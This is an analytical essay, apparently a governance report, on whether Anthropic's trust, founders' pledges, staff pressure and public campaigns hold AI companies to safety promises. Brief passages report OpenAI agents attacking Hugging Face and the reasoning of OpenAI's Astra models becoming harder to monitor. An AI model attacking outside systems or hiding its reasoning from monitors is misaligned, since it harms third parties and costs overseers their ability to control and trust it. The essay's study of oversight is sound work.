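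Some safeguard against the trustees is reasonable, because no voter or shareholder elects them, they choose their own successors, and they might turn out to be incompetent or use the company for their own purposes. But a trust is a weak check on any group that can remove it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post written before the 2026 charter, a critic worried that stockholders could overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not published the terms.

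If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement gives staff a veto over any attempt by the founders to weaken the trust. That veto protects the trust only if enough staff disagree with the founders. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, about 97% of its staff sided with him, and similar support for Anthropic's founders would leave the trustees with little protection. Anthropic's staff might vote differently, since many joined out of fear of a catastrophe. But they also own shares, and the founders chose many of them.

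### The case for the trust

The best argument for Anthropic's structure is that it keeps investors from forcing the company to put profit first. Trustees own no Anthropic equity, so unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, they would not lose money by opposing a release. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but cannot use that stake to choose directors. This limit is especially useful for Google, which also competes with Anthropic.

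Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because a trust with no financial stake also elects most of its board. Morley and his co-authors called the trust a "modest experiment" in pursuing both profit and the public good.

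However, removing investors' votes doesn't remove financial pressure. Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers roughly $900 billion over many years, almost all for computing power and the related buildings and equipment. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. Some suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not.

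Sharma urges boards to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. For Anthropic, 90 days of those payments come to about $17 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that the share sale would bring in about $117 billion more. Anthropic could therefore pay these bills for 90 days even with no revenue, though it would also have wages and other expenses. The listing exposed Anthropic to daily swings in its share price, but it also made a short pause much easier to afford.

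### The case against it

Critics' first objection is that the trustees and directors have very wide discretion. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has a lot of leeway in how it measures its benefit to humanity. A director could defend either a delay or a quick release as benefiting humanity without clearly breaking the rules.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Since those first appointments, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

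It is also debatable whether the trustees have the right expertise. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, America's central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

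None of them is known mainly for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who is, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a similar complaint that at least one director the trust chose for the board showed no visible focus on extreme risks.

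The complaint has some merit, but the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which people can do well without being able to test a model. Bernanke may understand better than most safety researchers how institutions resist pressure. Anthropic presented his appointment mainly as a way to understand AI's effects on workers and the economy, which is valuable but different from preventing a catastrophe. Technical knowledge matters more when the trust has to approve a risk report. Trustees who can't assess the report's argument themselves would have to rely on the company's experts or ask for an outside review.

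Hardly any outsider could make the trustees do their job. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion the day after trading began, and about a third of its shares have no general vote, so a 10% stake would be worth around $100 billion. The much lower threshold for suing over the directors' balancing duty doesn't apply to this agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but they are the people it is meant to govern.

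The listing did make more information about the trust public. On 7 October loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and within three weeks Anthropic filed it with the documents for the share sale. Securities law will continue to require disclosures that Anthropic could previously have refused to make.

Outsiders have so far seen very little evidence of how the trustees use their power. The trustees are not known to have overruled management on a safety question. The directors they appointed joined the unanimous vote to drop the pause promise, so those directors either found the argument convincing or weren't willing to vote against it. Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure (*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

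### The founders' pledge to give away 80%

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, while Ortutay describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth. The difference is probably small, since most of their wealth must be in Anthropic. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, a founder with 240 million shares would have stock worth about $21.3 billion. Keeping the pledge at that price would mean giving away about $17.1 billion and keeping about $4.3 billion.

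The pledge is fairly good evidence that personal wealth is not the founders' only motive, because someone who cared only about wealth would keep all the money. But $4.3 billion is more than most people could spend in a lifetime, so the pledge would reduce the founders' comfort much less than their wealth. Most of the money has also not been given yet, and a donor can abandon a public pledge unless they have signed a binding agreement or already handed over the shares.

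The pledge is much weaker evidence about whether the founders want power. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, because that vote comes from the founders' special share. A donor can also keep the votes attached to shares given to a charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A founder who wanted to direct AI development could therefore give away nearly all the money without giving up much control. A donor with $17 billion to distribute also gains influence over the causes that receive it.

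The pledge also affects incentives. Suppose delaying a model would cut Anthropic's share price by 10%. A founder's stake would lose about $2.1 billion, but only about $430 million of that would be money the founder means to keep. If the founder didn't care what happened to the donated money, the pledge would reduce the personal cost of the delay by 80%.

People who pledge money to charity usually care what happens to it. A founder might value a donated dollar at 60 cents, the same rate at which Glaeser and Shleifer's nonprofit founder valued perks in the earlier example. The lost donations would then feel like a personal loss of about another $1 billion. In total, the delay would cost the founder the equivalent of about $1.45 billion, only a third less than without the pledge. A founder who values donated dollars as much as their own has as much reason to protect the share price as they did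 before the pledge.

So the pledge weakens the financial incentive least for the most generous founders, who may believe that a higher share price will save lives. A founder could offer stronger evidence by giving the shares now to a charity that votes them independently.

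## How far can staff hold their employer to its promises?

Employees seldom have legal documents that give them power over their company, as trustees and separate boards do, but a frontier lab can't build its models without its staff. In 2018 Google's staff pushed it out of a military contract, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman his job back. Both times, they quickly changed a single decision. Holding a company to a promise for years is harder, because the company can wait until the people who fought for the promise leave.

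### Scarce skills and a public voice

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes staff influence mainly to how few people can improve the best models. In 2025, competition for these researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that dismisses one loses their expertise, and a rival may well hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people.

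Researchers also have an audience on X, where their employers mostly let them argue about the AI race. Outsiders listen because researchers see new models before the public does. Someone close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. The complaint is still useful evidence of staff influence, because the person who made it had no wish to flatter the researchers.

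Most people who work on AI have much less leverage than this. The contractors in Nairobi who reviewed graphic material for ChatGPT in 2021 and 2022 earned less than $2 an hour. They also had serious complaints, but they were far easier to replace.

### Shares, confidentiality and dismissal

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set time, and anyone who resigns sooner loses them. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

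Confidentiality agreements can silence people even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported their argument that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", but that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies. Anthropic has since barred itself from using non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising concerns outside the company, though it can revise this policy.

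An employer can also dismiss people. Researchers with scarce skills will find other jobs, but they lose their access to the models and their part in internal arguments, which gave them most of their influence.

### Google's pledge against AI weapons

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Most Google staff learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles that listed four kinds of technology Google would not build, including weapons.

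Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5% had signed. The protesters succeeded partly because giving way cost Google little money. An executive had reportedly told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The protesters had wanted Google to promise never to build "warfare technology", but it ruled out only weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity.

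In October 2018 Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the Pentagon required, so it may not have given up much. In December 2022 it won a share of the successor contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, without having changed the pledge.

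On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of banned uses. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

Google's leaders had not changed much in the meantime. Pichai still ran the company, and Hassabis was one of the founders who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014. The pledge therefore probably did not fail because people with other aims took over. Hassabis may have changed his mind about the dangers, or come to put national advantage ahead of his older worry about weapons. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more respectable in the technology industry. But Google also dropped the other three bans, which someone who had only changed their mind about weapons could have kept.

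Competition had also grown. In 2018 Google could give up Maven without worrying much that a rival AI lab would gain from it. During 2024 OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses, and both Meta and Anthropic made their models available to American defence agencies.

Staff had also lost bargaining power. Google's parent company had more than doubled to about 183,000 people, and in January 2023 it had announced 12,000 job cuts. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. TIME reported that August that about 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter in May asking the lab to end its military contracts. They made up roughly 5% of the lab, about the same share as had signed across Google in 2018, but this time Google didn't give way. Google had made the pledge largely to satisfy its staff, and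 nobody else could enforce it, so once the company stopped fearing them it had much less reason to keep the pledge.

In 2026, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging resistance to military pressure for looser limits on AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had refused. A company's refusal is more effective, and harms the company less, if its competitors also refuse, so it made sense for the two workforces to act together. Curi reports that Anthropic's own researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which supports the view that staff helped to keep its refusal in place.

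### "Pacing the Frontier"

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a petition on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The petition had 1,324 signatories when Willison wrote about it a few days later.

The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said no company or country could easily slow down alone, so it asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it did not ask for a pause.

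Many of the signatories were the people a staff petition would normally be aimed at. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both posted their support. Google's official account posted nothing at first, though Hassabis had proposed an American-led standards body two weeks earlier. Mark Zuckerberg published his opposing view the same day, even though Zhao had signed.

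According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He wanted the government, not any single company, to hold the tools and decide when to use them. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed, perhaps 9% of the staff, whereas nearly everyone there had signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman.

The petition is weak evidence of staff leverage because it asked nothing of the signatories' employers. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would also like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, which would have been a more demanding request. There was also a legal reason to start with the US government, since companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face antitrust claims, as Benton (2026)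 notes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

The petition fits the view that competition is the main obstacle, since people at rival companies jointly asked for a way to slow everyone down. But they endorsed the tools for setting a limit, which is easier than endorsing the limit itself. Some critics quoted by Huxiu suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules because others were catching up.

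### A cancelled donation and two state bills

Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI rules (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). They had paid half of it, and some OpenAI employees had given money to the other side. At the end of September 2026 the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the rest. He told staff the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

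*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the arguments behind the decision. The Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) attributed the reversal to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. If that is right, the threat to leave worked much as Hirschman described, without anyone having to leave.

Brockman's own explanation is compatible with this, since his employees were a large part of the distraction, though there had also been a backlash outside the company. He didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation. Staff seem to have changed his incentives, by making the donation more trouble than it was worth to him, but not his motives or beliefs. They also did nothing about the first $25 million. Three weeks later The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates*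 (2026) was still criticising him for signing an AI safety accord while funding a group that fights state AI rules.

OpenAI changed its position on some of those rules. It backed an Illinois bill requiring transparency from AI developers and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but told Curi that the company bases its positions mainly on what it observes in its own models and how fast they are improving.

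People close to the AI companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and had moved from simply resisting it to seeking the most favourable rules they could get. All three explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate because the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI new evidence about its own models, strengthened the researchers' case inside the company and increased political pressure from outside, all in the same month. The late support for the California bill best fits the third explanation, because a company that expects a bill to pass loses little by endorsing it at the end.

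If staff did cause the change, it may matter more than a new company policy would have, because OpenAI can't repeal a state law.

### Resignations

In his resignation post, quoted by Axios, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. X's counter showed more than 115 million views by the next day. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he urged colleagues to rethink their own work.

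Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, so his resignation is better evidence about the race than about Anthropic's conduct.

Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at frontier labs since 2023. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was unusual because people who still worked there publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic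 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Anthropic deserves credit for letting Hubinger and Marks speak. But its leaders had been warning of catastrophe for years, so the two disagreed with them about very little. Less than three months later, the company paused general releases of new advanced models, but outsiders can't tell whether staff pressure contributed.

OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of its top safety and policy executives left in July, after several former colleagues had moved to Anthropic. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening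 its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism bears more directly on OpenAI's promises than Coxon's does on Anthropic's, because a company uses safety reports to tell the public whether it has followed its own rules.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

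Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

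*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had shared, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

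Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and a well-meaning researcher can break a sensible rule. But a company that wanted to discourage awkward contact with outside reviewers could give the same explanation OpenAI gave. In either case, the dismissals probably weakened staff leverage, because cautious employees will talk less with outside reviewers if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

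### The teams left behind

The dismissed staff were doing safety work that others can take over, but with some delay. Besides dealing with METR, Korbak had been trying to find out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Wang co-led the programme that builds the company's arguments that its models are safe, and Balesni worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

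The effect on morale is harder to establish. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak and work as they had before. The researchers were in a position to hear such fears, but they also had a grievance against the company. At Anthropic, Coxon's departure had nearly the opposite effect, at least on the senior colleagues who spoke up within hours. The difference makes sense, since resigning in protest draws attention to a worry that colleagues share, while an abrupt firing gives them a reason to keep quiet.

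OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in 2024, and its AGI Readiness team later that year. The departures may not have caused these decisions, which management made, because people may have left when they saw their team losing support. According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since it began in early 2025, but his exit alone is little evidence of how the team did without him. Figures on how many safety researchers left in the months after each departure, and on how much testing the remaining staff completed, would be much better evidence than accounts of morale.

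### Leave or stay?

A week after the dismissals, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that a careful company or country must win the race, because he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the systems they are racing toward. He also doesn't expect adequate regulation in time.

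Bengio also warns researchers about their own reasoning. He writes that for years he played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Someone with valuable shares has an even stronger motive to conclude that staying is the responsible choice. But Bengio has an interest too. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit AI lab with more than $200 million in new government commitments, and tells his readers that it lacks "people like you".

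He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders can also threaten to resign, as they seem to have done to some effect over Brockman's donation, though each person can carry out that threat only once. Hubinger appears to have stayed because he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Benton, whom he used to manage, vouches for his sincerity, noting that Hubinger was working on these risks long before there was money in language models.

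Benton says his former colleagues believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Which concern matters more depends partly on the person's job. The race may slow slightly when someone who trains models leaves, but if someone who tests them leaves and the company doesn't find an equally good replacement, the next model may come out just as soon with fewer checks. Bengio's advice is therefore stronger for people like Coxon, who trained models, than for the safety researchers most likely to follow it.

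The number of people who leave at once also matters. If the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition resigned together, the company would lose its chief scientist and chief research officer and would struggle to carry on as before. If they left one at a time over two years, OpenAI could replace most of them, and those who remained would have fewer allies in each new argument. Bengio asks each reader to reflect and decide individually, which makes gradual departures more likely.

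Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, where he could keep working on the companies' behaviour. He thinks politicians won't restrain AI development while they can't see what happens inside the labs, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that he will still need people inside the companies. Its investigators relied on Korbak as their technical contact, and OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after they published their report.

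## What happens to campaigns whose members want different things from AI?

People outside the AI companies cannot pressure them by resigning, so they mostly rely on having many supporters. To attract enough of them, campaigns bring together people who fear extinction, people who fear for their jobs, and people who distrust Silicon Valley. These people can often sign the same text without agreeing on what should happen next.

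### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared rules for making AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

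This was a fairly specific request, but the letter gave no way to measure a model's power. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation used in training. It also said that the institute's staff had written the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign it, so the signatories had never negotiated a common position.

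In *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development why they had signed. They emailed 143, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. One signatory worried most about extinction, while others worried about propaganda, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs or concentrated power.

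The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each worry was among all the signatories, but it does show that a signature was poor evidence of support for a pause. Many of these signatories agreed only that the publicity would do some good, unlike the people in Sunstein's examples, who agreed on a rule.

Some heads of AI companies signed too. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the first 1,100 or so signatories. None of their companies had a model as powerful as GPT-4, so a pause would have done them little harm and given them time to catch up.

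Musk registered xAI on 9 March, 13 days before the letter appeared, and announced it in July. He may have feared the race and wanted a careful competitor in it, as he had when he helped found OpenAI. He may also have wanted to slow OpenAI down. His signature is compatible with both motives because it committed him to nothing. He did not break the letter's terms either, since xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4.

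The labs never agreed to a pause. Sam Altman complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time". For a while, OpenAI was therefore doing roughly what the letter asked, but it had not promised to and could change course at any time. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4.

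The letter's wording also put off people on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. The researcher Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter drew attention away from harm AI was already causing.

### The 2025 superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a 30-word text. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people signed within weeks, and the total reached 134,015 by August 2026.

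*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the best-known supporters of a prohibition, including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. No head of a frontier lab is on the list.

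The coalition's members differed in their politics and in their reasons for demanding a prohibition. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Donald Trump, called building superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and also unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and sell advertising. If researchers proved that superintelligence could be controlled, that would meet Bengio's main objection, but Moore's moral objection would presumably remain. The coalition would then probably split over whether to lift the prohibition.

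The public seems to be divided in the same way. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a poll released with the statement found that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% thought it should wait until someone had confirmed it was safe. (The institute that released the poll also donates to Transformer's publisher.) Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because although only 5% supported unregulated development, some of those who want rules may still want America to win the race.

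The statement left most practical questions open, including who would enforce the prohibition, how many scientists make a consensus, and whether "buy-in" required a vote. The definition of superintelligence also varied. The institute's announcement described it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the statement's preamble said "essentially all". A company could plausibly build a system that met the first definition but not the second.

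Signatories disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. Russell said the text was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said experts "want to ban it", and another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the text an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the vagueness hid how hard the prohibition would be to enforce. Enforcement would take a global body with enormous power, he said, and few people would be happy to sign a statement describing one. Tegmark replied that campaigners had been right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to restrict. A vague demand can be a reasonable first step, but nobody can say a company has broken it until someone defines its terms, and the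 signatories would start to disagree at that point.

### The division within effective altruism

Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Many of them concluded years ago that advanced AI might cause human extinction, but they disagree about whether to help build it carefully or try to stop it.

Some effective altruists joined or funded AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest grant-maker, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Others want AI development stopped. Holly Elmore left a research job at an effective altruist think tank and went on to run the American branch of PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023.

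People who favour working with the companies have practical reasons for doing so. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers don't appear in weaker ones. A leading company can also make it harder for competitors to refuse a precaution by showing that it is workable, which protesters outside the company cannot do. After Anthropic published its safety framework, for example, other companies published their own.

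People who want to stop development can answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each supposed to be the careful company, and each added another competitor to the race. Safety-minded people who join these companies also give them talent and respectability.

Effective altruists disagree about whether to work inside AI companies or campaign for a halt, and most of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if they do nothing, 15% if they work inside the companies, and 2% if they campaign successfully for a halt. If the campaign has one chance in four of succeeding, the average risk is 15.5% (a quarter of 2% plus three-quarters of 20%), which is nearly as good as joining. If it has one chance in ten, the average is 18.2%, and joining is clearly better. But if competition from one more company adds five percentage points of risk,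 joining achieves nothing. Two people who want the same outcome could choose opposite careers because they disagree about the campaign's chances or about how much one more company speeds up the race.

The two strategies can also undermine each other. A politician is less likely to support a halt if worried experts inside the companies say it can't work, and a company is less likely to share confidential information with researchers who want to close it. Charities that hope to receive some of the shares Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away have a financial reason to soften their criticism of the company.

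Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its pause letter less than two years after investing in Anthropic. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) promoted a statement attacking the company he had helped to finance. Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, while advertising it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause as evidence that the company's commitments were worth little.

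That statement's signatories were a mixed group too. They included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI; Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models; and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical about extinction from AI. The statement called for curbing Anthropic's political influence and its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Both people who fear extinction and people who mainly dislike the rules Anthropic lobbies for could sign that.

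### The split in Stop AI

If campaigns broke up mainly because of mixed motives, a group with a single aim should be more stable. Stop AI, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, had a single aim, which according to Futurism was a "permanent global ban on the development of artificial superintelligence". Its members had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest in pursuit of that ban.

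In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, one of the founders of Stop AI, fell out with other members over the message for a protest. The group says he then assaulted its recently elected leader, Matthew Hall, who had refused him access to the group's funds. Kirchner reportedly told Hall that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled him, cut him off from the money, and told the police it was worried about the safety of AI developers. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Several members said they had never thought he was dangerous and were more worried about his health.

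These people agreed about the goal and, as far as anyone can tell, about how urgent it was, but they disagreed about what that urgency justified. Of two people who expect everyone to die soon, one may see patience as surrender, while the other may think violence would discredit the only movement trying to prevent those deaths. But the dispute was also about money and authority, so personal conflict may explain it as well as principle does. Nearly all the details come from Kirchner's opponents, since he has not been there to give his side.

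The group kept to nonviolent protest afterwards. It said it had removed both Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, during 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser, was sentenced to 14 days in jail over a protest. Willingness to go to jail is much better evidence of conviction than a signature, but so far it has put no more pressure on the companies than signatures have.

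### Do broad campaigns give up precision?

Comparing the main texts gives some support to the idea that campaigns trade precision for numbers.

| Text | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months | 31,810 signatures |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
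| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | 134,015 signatures by August 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 34 principles | Unions, churches, conservative and progressive groups |
| Team Human, 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | Online creators with over 300 million subscribers |

The vaguer superintelligence statement attracted about four times as many signatures as the pause letter. AI had also become far more capable and worrying by then, so the wording may not explain much of the difference. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is stronger evidence that wording matters. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it two months after the pause letter, and it asked nothing of their companies. "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 petition by AI company staff, also won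 executives' support by asking for the means to slow down without asking anyone to do so.

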